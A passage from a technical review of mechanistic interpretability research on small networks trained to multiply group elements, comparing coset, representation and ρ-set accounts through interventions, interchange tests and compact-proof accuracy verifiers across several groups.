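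In the five-vector circuit, the difference comes from the random part of the noise, not from the shift in the mean. If every pre-activation moves by a fixed amount δ, with no randomness, the same cancellation as before shows that the logit of g under a shift of δ equals the logit of g⁻¹ under a shift of −δ, apart from a constant. Shifts of +1 and −1 therefore reduce the correct answer's lead equally.

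None of the accounts predicts the accuracies themselves, which depend on how large the pre-activations are compared with the noise.

### Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value

Stander and colleagues regard the result of replacing the ReLU with an absolute value as the strongest evidence from the interventions for their coset account. The absolute value keeps the negative pre-activations that the ReLU discards, so a neuron's output is zero only when its two parts cancel. They predicted that the network would keep its accuracy and that its loss would fall, and they argue that the representation account does not predict this.

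Wu and colleagues explain without cosets why replacing the ReLU with |u| lowers the loss. Since ReLU(u) = u/2 + |u|/2, and the linear halves cancel in the sum over pairs, only the |u|/2 terms reach the logits. The replacement therefore doubles the logits, which lowers the loss of any network that is already almost always right.

One further step, which Wu and colleagues do not take, gives the size of the drop. For an accurate network, the loss on one input is approximately the sum of e^(−m) over the wrong answers, where m is the correct answer's lead over each of them. Doubling the logits turns each term into e^(−2m). If n wrong answers are tied for second place and the others are much further behind, a loss of ℓ becomes

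n · (ℓ/n)² = ℓ²/n.

The square of the baseline loss is 3.9 × 10⁻¹². Since n is between 1 and 119, the new loss should be between 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ and 3.9 × 10⁻¹². The reported loss of 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ is in this range and corresponds to n ≈ 10. In the evenly spaced circuit with a sign score of weight 1, 13 wrong answers are tied for second place, so n = 13 and the predicted loss is 3.0 × 10⁻¹³.

The match is limited evidence because the table averages over runs. The average of squared losses is larger than the square of the average loss, and a few poorly trained networks could account for most of it. The sign circuit also complicates the comparison, since the output bias does not double when the neurons' outputs do. The four-neuron circuit with equal strengths needs no bias and doubles exactly, but the two-neuron version relies on the bias and has an unwanted preference for odd answers after the replacement.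 In the same modelled network, this would leave an average loss of about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰, about 300 times the reported value.

The claim that the representation account fails to predict the drop is too strong. Chughtai and colleagues proposed a formula that uses four ReLUs to multiply two matrix entries p and q. The four pre-activations, added with the formula's signs, sum to zero, so replacing the ReLUs with absolute values gives exactly 2pq. A network built this way would also double its logits. However, the representation account does not specify how the ReLUs multiply, and other implementations need not double the logits.

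### The same interventions on addition modulo 53

Wu and colleagues tested how specific these results are by repeating the interventions on networks that cannot use cosets. They trained 128 networks to add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the only subgroups are {0} and the whole group, and neither divides the numbers into useful blocks. They trained these networks for fewer steps, so the starting loss is higher.

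| Change to the network | Mean accuracy | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| none | 99.55% | 0.0711 |
| swap the left and right embeddings | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| flip the sign of both embeddings | 99.69% | 0.0663 |
| flip the sign of the left embedding | 0% | 17.2 |
| flip the sign of the right embedding | 0% | 17.2 |
| replace the ReLU by the absolute value | 99.88% | 0.0045 |
| add noise with mean 0 and width 0.1 | 99.51% | 0.0752 |
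| add noise with mean 0 and width 1 | 76.90% | 0.829 |
| add noise with mean 1 and width 1 | 49.80% | 1.79 |
| add noise with mean −1 and width 1 | 83.17% | 0.780 |

Every change that badly damaged the S_5 networks also badly damaged these networks. Flipping both signs did no harm, taking the absolute value lowered the loss, and noise with mean 1 did more damage than noise with mean −1. The drop in loss from taking the absolute value again fits a squared loss, since 0.0711² ≈ 0.0051. The cancellation is only approximate here, because exact doubling would not have changed the accuracy.

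The failure after the swap, in particular, supports the view that the intervention mismatches the embeddings and the linear layer, whatever the embeddings encode. Addition is commutative, so a network that received its two inputs in the opposite order would still answer correctly.

A defender of the coset account could point out that the two kinds of network have something in common. In the circuit that Wu and colleagues describe for modular addition, the neurons differ in a phase φ. With x and y written as angles, the pre-activation is

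cos(x + φ) + cos(y + φ) = 2 cos((x − y)/2) · cos((x + y)/2 + φ).

The first factor is never zero when the modulus is odd, so the two halves of the neuron cancel only for particular values of x + y. The coset neurons likewise cancel only for particular products. The interventions could have refuted the claim that the neurons cancel in this way, but they did not. This kind of cancellation does not require subgroups, however, so the results are not evidence that the network uses them. Wu and colleagues conclude that such interventions can give strong evidence against an account but only weaker evidence for one, and they offer accuracy guarantees as a complementary test.

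### Exchanging a single intermediate variable

All ten conditions either leave the network unchanged or change it as a whole. Causal abstraction, a framework that Stander and colleagues cite as an inspiration, offers a more precise test. The researcher writes an account as a small causal model whose variables stand for the intermediate results the network supposedly computes. In an interchange intervention, the researcher then runs the network on two inputs, copies the activations for one variable from the second run into the first, and checks whether the output changes as the causal model predicts.

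For the five-vector circuit, a suitable variable to intervene on is the object that x sends to 1. The five neurons that share the left vector b_1 all depend on x through this object. One can recompute only their left parts using a donor permutation x′ and leave everything else unchanged.

Suppose x = y = e, so the correct answer is e, and the donor sends 5 to 1. The altered network then has contradictory information, because object 5 goes to both 1 and 5, and object 1 goes nowhere.

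In the coset account, a candidate z's score increases with the number of memberships it shares with the product. The identity and the swap of 1 and 5 each match four of the five left parts, and no other candidate matches as many. The representation account gives the same result, because changing the variable replaces the first row of the permutation matrix P(x), and a trace with P(z) counts the same matches.

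The ρ-set circuit penalizes a candidate z according to how far the left parts exceed the right parts. With a = (4, 2, 0, −2, −4), the donor changes the left values from (4, 2, 0, −2, −4) to (−4, 2, 0, −2, −4) and leaves the right values unchanged. A candidate has no penalty if, for every j, the left value for z(j) is no larger than the right value for j. There are two choices for z(5), then two each for z(4), z(3) and z(2), and one for z(1), so sixteen candidates are tied with no penalty.

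| Account | Candidates tied for first place, donor sends 2 to 1 | Candidates tied for first place, donor sends 5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| coset memberships as yes-or-no facts | 2 | 2 |
| multiplication of permutation matrices | 2 | 2 |
| five-vector ρ-set circuit | 2 | 16 |

These predictions can be derived from the formulas before anyone looks at the altered network, and for one of the two donors, the ρ-set account's prediction differs from that of the earlier accounts. The difference is clearer with a sign circuit, whose neurons favor even answers if they keep their original inputs. Under the earlier accounts, the network should then still answer e, while under the ρ-set account, eight even candidates should tie.

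Nobody appears to have published a test on the S_5 networks that exchanges one intermediate variable between two inputs. Stander and colleagues mention causal interchange interventions in their paper's list of author contributions, but their results do not include such an exchange.

The closest published experiment used a different kind of network. In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, Zhang and Li (2026) trained recurrent networks to track a running product of group elements, updating an internal state after each element. For A_5, they found a small number of directions in the state that encode the right coset Hq of the running product q. A right coset is enough for further updates, since (Hq)x = H(qx), even when H is not normal. They then swapped the state's components along these directions between two runs and fed both runs the same remaining inputs. Each run's later predictions followed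 the coset it had received from the other, as expected if the network uses this information.

The experiment shows that a trained network can carry a coset as a causally active variable, which none of the interventions on S_5 showed. However, it does not distinguish cosets from ρ-sets. In one network, the average state vectors for the 20 cosets of a three-element subgroup formed an approximate dodecahedron in three dimensions. The rotations of a dodecahedron form a copy of A_5 and permute its 20 corners, so the corners are also a ρ-set of a three-dimensional irrep.

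### Whether incompatible accounts can pass the same tests

Interchange tests are stricter than the ten conditions, but a network can pass them for more than one algorithm. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined networks small enough to search exhaustively for candidate explanations. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computes the exclusive-or of two bits. They took two algorithms that compute the answer through different intermediate steps and searched for groups of neurons that could represent those steps. They scored each match by the share of exchanges after which the network and the algorithm agreed. Both algorithms scored perfectly, each with several different groups of neurons.

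Méloux and colleagues call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of criteria. By that definition, two explanations conflict if they describe the same behavior at the same level of simplification but propose different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

The coset and representation accounts name different intermediate variables, but for the subgroups H_i the 25 memberships are the entries of P(xy). An interchange that changes a membership therefore also changes the matching matrix entry, and the two accounts predict the same output. For these subgroups, they differ in how the neurons compute the 25 values, so an interchange test would have to intervene within that computation to distinguish the accounts.

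Whether an intervention can distinguish the three accounts also depends on which parts are exchanged. If one copies the left parts for objects 1 and 2 together, from a donor that differs from x only by a swap of those two objects, the altered values still describe a permutation, and all three accounts predict the product for the donor. The exchange that distinguishes them puts the network into a state that no input can produce. Critics could object that behavior in such a state is weak evidence about ordinary inputs.

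A causal model that correctly predicts the effect of each single exchange may still fail to predict the effect of a combined one. *Learning Joint Interventional Effects from Single-Variable Interventions in Additive Models* (2025), a paper on general causal inference, describes two causal models that have the same observations and the same results whenever a single variable is changed. When both variables are set at once, the outcome has probability 0 in one model and p² in the other, where p is strictly positive.

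*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) concludes about interpretability in general that evidence identifies a class of explanations that fit it equally well, not a single true one. Experiments could still settle some disagreements about the group networks. For example, the coset and ρ-set accounts predict different outputs for the donor that sends 5 to 1.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats this non-identifiability as one of four ways in which interpretability research fails. Another is a mismatch between what a study measures and what it claims, as when researchers decode a concept from a network and report that the network computes it. The same objection could be raised against the 2023 paper's recovery of ρ(xy) from the hidden layer.

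*Position* (2026) proposes that researchers making a causal claim list the assumptions under which their evidence supports it, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if that assumption failed. For the ten conditions, the critical assumption is that a network without cosets would have responded differently, and the control on addition modulo 53 contradicts it.

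## Accuracy guarantees as a test of an explanation

The results of the interventions on the S_5 networks fitted every account about equally well, so Wu and colleagues added a different kind of test. They turned an explanation into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a given trained network, then checked whether the program was faster than trying all 14,400 inputs. The idea is that someone who understands how a network works should not have to try every input to know that it is accurate.

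Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced the method on a simpler task. They trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. From the weights they worked out that the network pays much more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. They then wrote 102 programs that rely on this explanation to different degrees. Some use a property they proved for this type of network: if it is right on certain simpler sequences, with at most three different numbers, it is also right on the full sequence. Four of the programs show the trade-off, with guarantees averaged over the 151 networks:

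| Program | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| try every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| check only the simpler sequences | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| also assume the worst over all sufficiently small numbers at once | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| the same, with a cruder way of bounding sums | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The guarantee weakens as the program gets shorter because the program uses worst-case bounds for everything it does not compute. Gross and colleagues describe their proofs as "pessimal" ablations, which replace the unexplained parts of a network with the values that would most harm its performance. They also found that, among programs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be tighter for networks that matched the explanation more closely.

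### Verifiers and soundness

Wu and colleagues call such a program a verifier. It takes the network's parameters θ, the group G and an explanation π, written as a list of labels for the neurons, and it returns a number. It has to satisfy one condition, called soundness:

V(θ, G, π) ≤ accuracy of the network θ on G, for every θ and every π

The bound must hold even if the explanation is wrong. A program that trusted π without checking it would be unsound, because π could contain a false claim of 100% accuracy. A sound verifier must therefore check any part of π that the bound depends on.

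Two sound verifiers need no explanation at all. One always returns 0, which is never above the true accuracy and takes no time to compute. The other is brute force, which runs the network on every input pair and returns the exact accuracy. A good explanation should make something in between possible, with a bound well above 0 in less time than brute force. A record of the verifier's run, together with the general argument that the verifier is sound, is a mathematical proof about that particular network. The length of the proof is proportional to the running time, which is why Wu and colleagues speak of compact proofs. (They set aside rounding errors, so strictly the guarantee is about the network evaluated with exact arithmetic.)

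### From an explanation to a bound

Their verifiers work in four steps:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealized network of the same shape, whose weights follow the explanation exactly.
2. For each input pair, find a lower bound M on the idealized network's margin, which is the correct logit minus the highest wrong one.
3. For each input pair, find an upper bound L on how far the real network's logits are from the idealized ones.
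4. Count the pairs for which M is greater than L. Their share of all pairs is the guaranteed accuracy.

Write f for the real network's logits and f̃ for the idealized ones. The distance in step 3 is

max over wrong z of |f̃(z) − f(z)|, plus f̃(xy) − f(xy).

Replacing the idealized network with the real one raises a wrong logit by at most the first term and lowers the correct logit by the second, so the correct answer's lead shrinks by at most L. If M is greater than L, the real network is right on that pair. If M is smaller, the network may still be right, but the verifier does not count the pair.

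For the ρ-set account, π gives each neuron an irrep, a ρ-set, the vectors a, b and b′, and a strength. The verifier first checks that the irrep's matrices permute the vectors, that all neurons in a circuit share the same a, and that the strengths are balanced. It then computes the idealized weights from the ρ-set formula.

### Why the verifier needs less arithmetic than brute force

For each of the |G|² input pairs, a brute-force check multiplies the outputs of m neurons by their weights for |G| candidate answers. This takes m|G|³ multiplications, or about 221 million for S_5 with 128 neurons. Steps 2 and 3 would each take as many if the verifier computed every logit.

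Because of bi-equivariance, the correct answer leads by the same amount on every pair, so step 2 needs only one forward pass, on (e, e), to find the idealized margin. This takes 128 × 120 = 15,360 multiplications. In the earlier five-vector example, M is 2.

The real network is only approximately bi-equivariant, so step 3 still has to go through all the pairs. Wu and colleagues save work by bounding the distance without computing the logits. Let h be the list of the 128 neuron outputs for one input pair, and let u(z) be the list of output weights for candidate z. With tildes for the idealized versions, the difference between the two logits of z is

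(u(z) − ũ(z)) · h + ũ(z) · (h − h̃) + the difference in bias.

A dot product is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths. The verifier therefore computes once the greatest lengths of u(z) − ũ(z) and of ũ(z) over all candidates z, and then needs only the lengths of h and h − h̃ for each input pair. The total computation grows as m|G|², which is about 1.8 million for S_5.

This bound assumes that the errors align in the worst possible way. If they pointed in random directions in 128 dimensions, a typical dot product would be about 9% of the limit, so L can be several times larger than the actual distance.

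Brute force took 2.20 seconds on average and the ρ-set verifier 0.75 seconds, so the verifier was about three times faster, much less than the ratio of 120 between m|G|³ and m|G|². That ratio ignores constant factors, and the verifier handles several lists of 128 numbers for each pair where the simple count has one. Much of both times is also probably overhead, since the laptop processor Wu and colleagues used can do 221 million multiplications in well under a second. The verifier's advantage should increase for larger groups, since the ratio grows with |G|.

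### The bounds for 100 networks

Wu and colleagues ran the verifiers on their 100 S_5 networks.

| Verifier | Networks | Mean guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| brute force | all 100 | 100% |
| coset account | all 100 | 0% |
| ρ-set account | all 100 | 50.4% |
| ρ-set account | the 55 that fit the account | 91.7% |

The ρ-set verifier's guarantees average 50.4%, but it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks and no accuracy for roughly half. All of the guaranteed accuracy comes from the 55 networks that fit the account, because their guarantees average 91.7%, and 55% of that is 50.4%. The 45 networks with strong bounds must therefore be among those 55, and the other ten have bounds that average between 54% and 77%.

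Wu and colleagues decided by inspection which networks fit, and they looked for deviations in the networks whose bounds had turned out poor. The 91.7% figure is therefore an average over networks they chose partly in light of the bounds. The 45 strong bounds do not depend on this choice.

A further check supports the account for the networks that fit it. When Wu and colleagues replaced all of these networks' weights with the idealized ones, the loss fell in every case, so the part of the weights that the account leaves out was slightly harming the networks' answers.

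### How the other networks depart from the account

The 45 networks that do not fit the account differ from it in one or both of two ways. In some, the vector a varies between the neurons of a circuit. This breaks bi-equivariance, so one forward pass no longer determines the margin for every input. These networks had higher loss and larger weights than those with a constant a, and Wu and colleagues suggest that training reached a worse solution by chance.

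Other networks lack neurons for some of the pairs (b, b′). The five-vector circuit shows that this is a serious departure. Suppose only the neuron for i = 1 and j = 5 is missing. If y sends 5 to l, x sends m to 1, and a_m is greater than a_l, that neuron would have fired and penalized the candidate that swaps l and m between applying y and applying x. Without the neuron, this candidate has no penalty and ties with the correct answer. This happens for ten of the 25 equally likely combinations of l and m, so the circuit has a tie for first place on 40% of inputs.

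A sign circuit would break these ties, because a swap changes the parity. But if another entry of a lies between a_l and a_m, a 3-cycle also goes unpenalized and has the right parity, so ties remain on 24% of inputs. Trained networks with missing pairs still answer almost all inputs correctly, so their remaining neurons must compensate in a way the formula does not describe. Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks approximate the full sum much as one estimates an integral from a limited number of points.

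The 45 networks have both irrep sparsity and coset concentration, so those properties did not reveal these departures. Wu and colleagues write that they found the gap in their understanding by trying and failing to prove bounds.

### Why the coset verifier guaranteed nothing

The coset account does not specify enough about the weights to imply that a network is accurate, so Wu and colleagues had to add three conditions. They proved that a network of coset neurons answers every input correctly if it meets them. First, the network has no output bias. Second, each neuron's output weight is the same for all candidates outside its coset and smaller for those inside it. Third, some set of cosets singles out every element of the group, and for each coset in that set, at least one of its neurons fires whenever xy lies outside the coset.

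Their verifier assigns each coset the smallest total activation that its neurons have on any input whose product lies outside the coset. This is very pessimistic for ReLU neurons. In the exact five-vector circuit, each coset has one neuron, which outputs zero on half of the inputs whose product lies outside the coset. The verifier would therefore assign every coset zero, find no margin and guarantee 0% accuracy. Yet the circuit is right on all 14,400 inputs, and every neuron in it fits the coset account's description.

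The trained networks' margins were not exactly zero, but Wu and colleagues report that the distance bound was far larger than the margins. The output bias added to the problem because it is large in the trained networks and the coset account does not cover it. Wu and colleagues therefore also trained networks without a bias, but the verifier still gave no accuracy guarantee.

The coset account could support a verifier with tighter bounds. If a neuron's output weight takes one value on its coset and another value everywhere else, a candidate's logit depends only on the five cosets of this kind that contain it, plus its parity if there is a sign circuit. The program could add up the activations for each of the 25 cosets and then compute each logit with about six additions, where brute force needs 128 multiplications. It would find the idealized margin of every input pair exactly, with roughly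 a twentieth of the arithmetic of brute force. The arithmetic would still grow with the cube of the group's size, and the calculation would not show why the margins are positive. But the vacuous bounds that Wu and colleagues report come from one way of formalizing the coset account, so they do not rule out useful bounds from another.

The representation account never went through the same test. Wu and colleagues write that they could not get useful bounds from the explanations in earlier work, but the only such verifier they describe is the one for cosets. They label the ρ-set verifier "irrep", which makes it easy to mistake for a test of the representation account. The representation account treats the ReLU layer as a black box, so it does not give the neuron weights that an idealized network would need. According to the account, though, the unembedding uses only 17 dimensions in a network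 with the standard and sign irreps. Computing the logits through these 17 dimensions would take about 4,200 multiplications per input pair instead of 15,360. A verifier could try this and bound the remainder, but it would still have to compute every logit for every pair.

### What a bound is evidence for

A tight bound from the ρ-set verifier is strong evidence for the account in that network. The verifier compares the trained network, neuron by neuron, with one built from the formula, so L can be small only if the trained weights are close to the formula. Because the verifier is sound, no choice of explanation can raise the bound above the network's true accuracy.

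The accuracy bound is evidence for an explanation only in combination with the running time, since brute force reaches 100% without any explanation. Making a two-second computation three times faster has no practical value, and Gross and colleagues present their method mainly as a way to measure the quality of an explanation. The 0.75 seconds include only the time to check the explanation, not the time to find it. An automated procedure labels the neurons, and because one of its steps (a clustering of the vectors) is fragile, Wu and colleagues ran it several times for each network and kept the labels with the best bound. Any bound obtained this way is valid.

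A vacuous bound is much weaker evidence against an explanation, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. Turning an informal account into a program involves choices, and some of the pessimistic steps they chose for the coset verifier may have been unnecessary. They had also proposed the rival account. A sound verifier cannot overstate a network's accuracy, but it can understate the accuracy that an explanation can guarantee.

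Even an explanation that its proposers consider correct can give loose bounds. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied networks that add modulo 59 and explained the hidden layer as an approximation to a formula. In their main network, the relative error of this approximation was between 3% and 5% when measured on every input, but the bounds they could prove in time proportional to the number of neurons were between 48% and 70%. They attribute the gap to errors that partly cancel between neighboring neurons, which they did not know how to compute efficiently.

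Wu and colleagues also tried to use their results to bound the loss but found no meaningful bounds. Accuracy requires only that the correct answer score higher than every other answer, while a low loss requires it to lead by a large margin. If the verifier can prove only that the correct answer leads by 1, the loss on that input could still be as high as 3.8, compared with 4.79 for guessing evenly. Proving a loss below 0.1 would require a lead of about 7.

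### Whether the method scales

The group networks have one hidden layer, so errors have little chance to build up. Gross and colleagues had this problem with their transformers, where attention multiplies several matrices. Replacing each matrix with a simpler one caused only a small error, but the worst-case combination of these errors was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the bound trivial. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't compound in practice. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a paper on how to judge explanations in interpretability, describes extending such guarantees to much larger models as an open problem and calls useful bounds for those models a gold standard.

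Researchers also have to write each proof by hand for a particular model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposed automating this step with crosscoders, which are auxiliary networks that describe the activations of many layers using one shared list of features. A general recipe would turn any crosscoder into a proof about its model. The proof would bound the error layer by layer. At each layer, it would multiply the previous bound by the most that the layer can stretch a difference between two inputs, then add the error that arises in that layer.

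The team tried this on small language models that write stories. The bounds were informative within a single layer of neurons but vacuous for the full model. Much of the error comes from features that act on the same neuron, because the proof treats each neuron as if only its strongest feature mattered. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounted for about 30% of the total input from features to a neuron. Training the crosscoder with a penalty on the other features raised this share to 80% but increased reconstruction error by 20%.

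*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses existing tools for verifying neural networks to find circuits in vision models, and proves that these circuits agree with the full model across a continuous region of inputs, rather than proving a level of accuracy. This guarantee establishes which parts of a network are sufficient for its behavior in that region, but it does not require an account of the algorithm those parts carry out, which is where the three accounts of the group networks differ.

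## Cyclic, dihedral and other groups

Most of the evidence so far comes from S_5, an unusually convenient group. Its standard irrep permutes only five vectors, all its irreps can be written with real matrices, and it has 156 subgroups whose cosets neurons can concentrate on. Small networks also learn addition modulo a prime, which has none of these advantages.

### Seven groups and two architectures

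Chughtai and colleagues repeated their measurements on seven groups. Three of them, A_5, S_5 and S_6, consist of permutations. The cyclic groups C_113 and C_118 are the integers under addition modulo 113 and 118, and the dihedral groups D_59 and D_61 are the rotations and reflections of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides. For each group they trained four one-hidden-layer networks and four transformers. The tables show averages over the four runs, and the variance shares include only the irreps used in a network's logits. The hidden-layer column combines ρ(x), ρ(y) and ρ(xy), and the next column gives the part due to ρ(xy) alone.

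One-hidden-layer networks:

| Group | Left embedding | Unembedding | Hidden layer | ρ(xy) alone | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C_113 | 99.5% | 98.1% | 90.3% | 12.0% | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.9 × 10⁻³ | 5.95 |
| C_118 | 99.8% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 13.3% | 5.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 8.72 |
| D_59 | 99.7% | 98.5% | 87.7% | 12.4% | 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 12.37 |
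| D_61 | 99.3% | 98.3% | 87.6% | 12.5% | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 12.00 |
| S_5 | 100% | 94.1% | 88.9% | 12.1% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 11.72 |
| S_6 | 99.7% | 93.7% | 86.4% | 9.0% | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 12.17 |
| A_5 | 99.0% | 93.3% | 86.7% | 10.3% | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.82 |

Transformers:

| Group | Embedding | Neurons to logits | Hidden layer | ρ(xy) alone | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
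|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C_113 | 95.2% | 99.5% | 92.1% | 16.8% | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.1 × 10⁻² | 9.42 |
| C_118 | 94.1% | 99.6% | 94.6% | 17.1% | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.26 | 15.93 |
| D_59 | 98.6% | 98.5% | 85.0% | 10.9% | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 46.42 |
| D_61 | 98.3% | 97.4% | 85.6% | 11.1% | 1.6 × 10⁻² | 9.6 × 10⁻² | 41.64 |
| S_5 | 99.8% | 100% | 85.3% | 10.2% | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 17.77 |
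| S_6 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 86.3% | 9.4% | 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 291.67 |
| A_5 | 97.5% | 97.4% | 83.6% | 8.2% | 4.9 × 10⁻² | 7.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 19.76 |

For both architectures and every group, the networks concentrate on a few irreps and depend on ρ(xy). Excluded loss, which leaves out the ρ(xy) directions, is always higher than the loss from uniform guessing, which ranges from 4.1 (A_5) to 6.6 (S_6). The transformers consistently learned fewer irreps than the simpler networks, despite having more parameters.

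Keeping only the ρ(xy) directions of a network's irreps lowered the loss for S_5, S_6 and A_5 in both architectures. For the cyclic groups, it raised the loss by a factor of about 400 to 700 in the one-hidden-layer networks and more than a million in the C_118 transformers. Networks trained on cyclic groups evidently rely on something outside the directions that the representation account assigns to them. For the dihedral groups, the restriction lowered the loss in the one-hidden-layer networks and raised it in the transformers. Chughtai and colleagues' summary that a network does no worse under this restriction therefore does not hold for the cyclic groups or the dihedral transformers.

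### Solids in the weights

The ρ-set account extends beyond S_5, though less well. Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S_4 and 100 on A_5. Some irreps of these groups are three-dimensional, so one can draw the vectors they permute. In a network trained on S_4, the vectors read from the weights were the four corners of a tetrahedron, whose 24 symmetries permute the corners in every possible way. In a network trained on A_5, they were the 12 corners of an icosahedron. A_5 is the group of the icosahedron's 60 rotations, and five of these leave any given corner in place, so there are 60/5 = 12 corners.

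A circuit with one neuron for every ordered pair of vectors needs 16 neurons for the tetrahedron and 144 for the icosahedron. The S_5 networks had only 128 neurons, too few for the icosahedron, but the A_5 networks had 256. A_5 also has irreps that need fewer neurons than the icosahedron. Its four-dimensional irrep permutes five vectors and would need 25, and its five-dimensional irrep permutes six and would need 36. The size of the smallest ρ-set predicted fairly well which irreps S_5 networks learn most often, but at least one A_5 network used an irrep that needs many more neurons than these two.

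The verifier based on the ρ-set account produced useful accuracy guarantees for some networks on both S_4 and A_5. However, 48% of the S_4 networks and 78% of the A_5 networks did not fit the account, compared with 45% for S_5, usually because pairs of vectors were missing. Wu and colleagues had given the A_5 networks a wider hidden layer and a weaker penalty on large weights partly to prevent this, but neither change made much difference. Individual neurons still followed the formula in all the groups Wu and colleagues examined, so the account fails in describing how the neurons combine.

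Wu and colleagues observed that pairs tend to go missing in groups whose ρ-sets are large relative to the group. One can work out the smallest set for a faithful irrep from the subgroups that fix a vector:

| Group | Elements | Vectors in the smallest set | Neurons for all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_6 | 720 | 6 | 36 |
| S_5 | 120 | 5 | 25 |
| A_5 | 60 | 5 | 25 |
| S_4 | 24 | 4 | 16 |
| D_59 | 118 | 59 | 3,481 |
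| D_61 | 122 | 61 | 3,721 |
| C_113 | 113 | 113 | 12,769 |
| C_118 | 118 | 118 | 13,924 |

Permutation groups are the favorable case because S_n has n! elements but always permutes n vectors. In a dihedral group, the best vector lies on a mirror line of the polygon. Only the identity and one reflection fix it, so the number of vectors needed is half the number of group elements.

### Addition modulo a prime

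C_113, like addition modulo 53, has no subgroups with useful cosets, so the exact coset account does not restrict neurons in a network trained on this group.

The nontrivial real irreps of the cyclic group C₁₁₃ rotate the plane by ωx, and only the identity fixes a nonzero vector, so the smallest ρ-set is the corners of a regular 113-gon. These corners form 12,769 ordered pairs, the same number as the task's input pairs. A network with that many neurons could memorize the table.

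The representation account covers cyclic groups, since it started from the modular-addition algorithm, but it does not explain how the ReLUs multiply. Explaining what the neurons do requires the version of the ρ-set formula that Wu and colleagues proposed for irreps that cannot be written as real matrices of the same size.

Irreps over the complex numbers come in three types, which differ in the average of χ(g²) over the group. The average is 1 for real irreps, which can be written with real matrices, 0 for complex irreps, whose characters take non-real values, and −1 for quaternionic irreps, whose characters are real but which cannot be written with real matrices. (The appendix by Wu and colleagues leaves out the square, but without it the average would be zero for every nontrivial irrep.) In preliminary experiments, Wu and colleagues rewrote complex and quaternionic irreps as real matrices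 of twice the size and fitted each neuron's three coefficient matrices as before. The matrices had rank one for real irreps, rank two for complex ones and rank four for quaternionic ones. In the complex case, the two directions were conjugates of each other and had equal strength. They speculate that the network runs the same circuit with complex numbers and takes the real part.

For addition, the complex irreps are the one-dimensional functions e^{iωx}, and the proposal can be written out in full. The vectors b and b′ become two angles, α and β. Up to scaling, the neuron's weights are

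w_l(x) = cos(ωx + α), w_r(y) = cos(ωy + β), w_u(z) = cos(ωz + α + β).

The output angle is the sum of the two input angles. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* reaches the same form through a different approach and calls it the simple neuron model.

If a network had a neuron for every pair (α, β), its logits would be a positive multiple of cos(ω(x + y − z)), the score in the representation account. Relabeling the angles absorbs x and y, as relabeling the vectors does in S_5. A trained network has at most a few hundred neurons, so it can include only a small sample of the pairs, and it remains to explain why that sample is enough.

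### The hidden layer as a numerical integral

Yip and colleagues answered this for transformers that add modulo 59. In their networks the attention layer is fixed and simply averages the two inputs. Both inputs therefore pass through the same weights, and each neuron has one angle φ for both, so α = β = φ. The average of the two cosines is then a product, by the same identity as for addition modulo 53:

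½[cos(ωx + φ) + cos(ωy + φ)] = cos(ω(x − y)/2) · cos(s + φ), where s = ω(x + y)/2.

The first factor does not depend on the neuron. The second contains the sum of the inputs, but at half the angle the output needs, so the ReLU has to double the angle.

Split the ReLU into u/2 + |u|/2 again and imagine infinitely many neurons whose angles φ cover the circle evenly. The output weight cos(ωz + 2φ) completes two cycles as φ goes around once. The linear half, cos(s + φ), completes one, so their product averages to zero. The absolute value repeats twice per turn:

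|cos(s + φ)| = 2/π + (4/3π) cos(2s + 2φ) + faster terms.

Only the second term has the same frequency as the output weight, so only that term survives the averaging. Because 2s = ω(x + y), the integral is

∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) · cos(ωz + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(ω(x + y − z)).

A real network approximates this integral with a sum, the usual way to estimate the area under a curve. Each neuron contributes one rectangle, whose height is the curve's value at the neuron's angle and whose width is the neuron's overall strength.

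The weights of their main network, which has 512 neurons, fit this description closely. For most neurons, a single frequency explained more than 96% of the variance of the pre-activation and more than 98% of the variance of the output weights. At one of the frequencies, the output angle was almost exactly twice the input angle (R² above 0.99). Neighboring angles were 0.054 radians apart on average, which implies about 116 neurons around the circle. The gaps had a standard deviation of 0.049, nearly as large as their mean, as they would if the points were randomly scattered. The angles therefore cover the circle without forming a regular grid, and the sum is accurate because there are many of them. Yip and colleagues report that the findings generalized to another 150 transformers.

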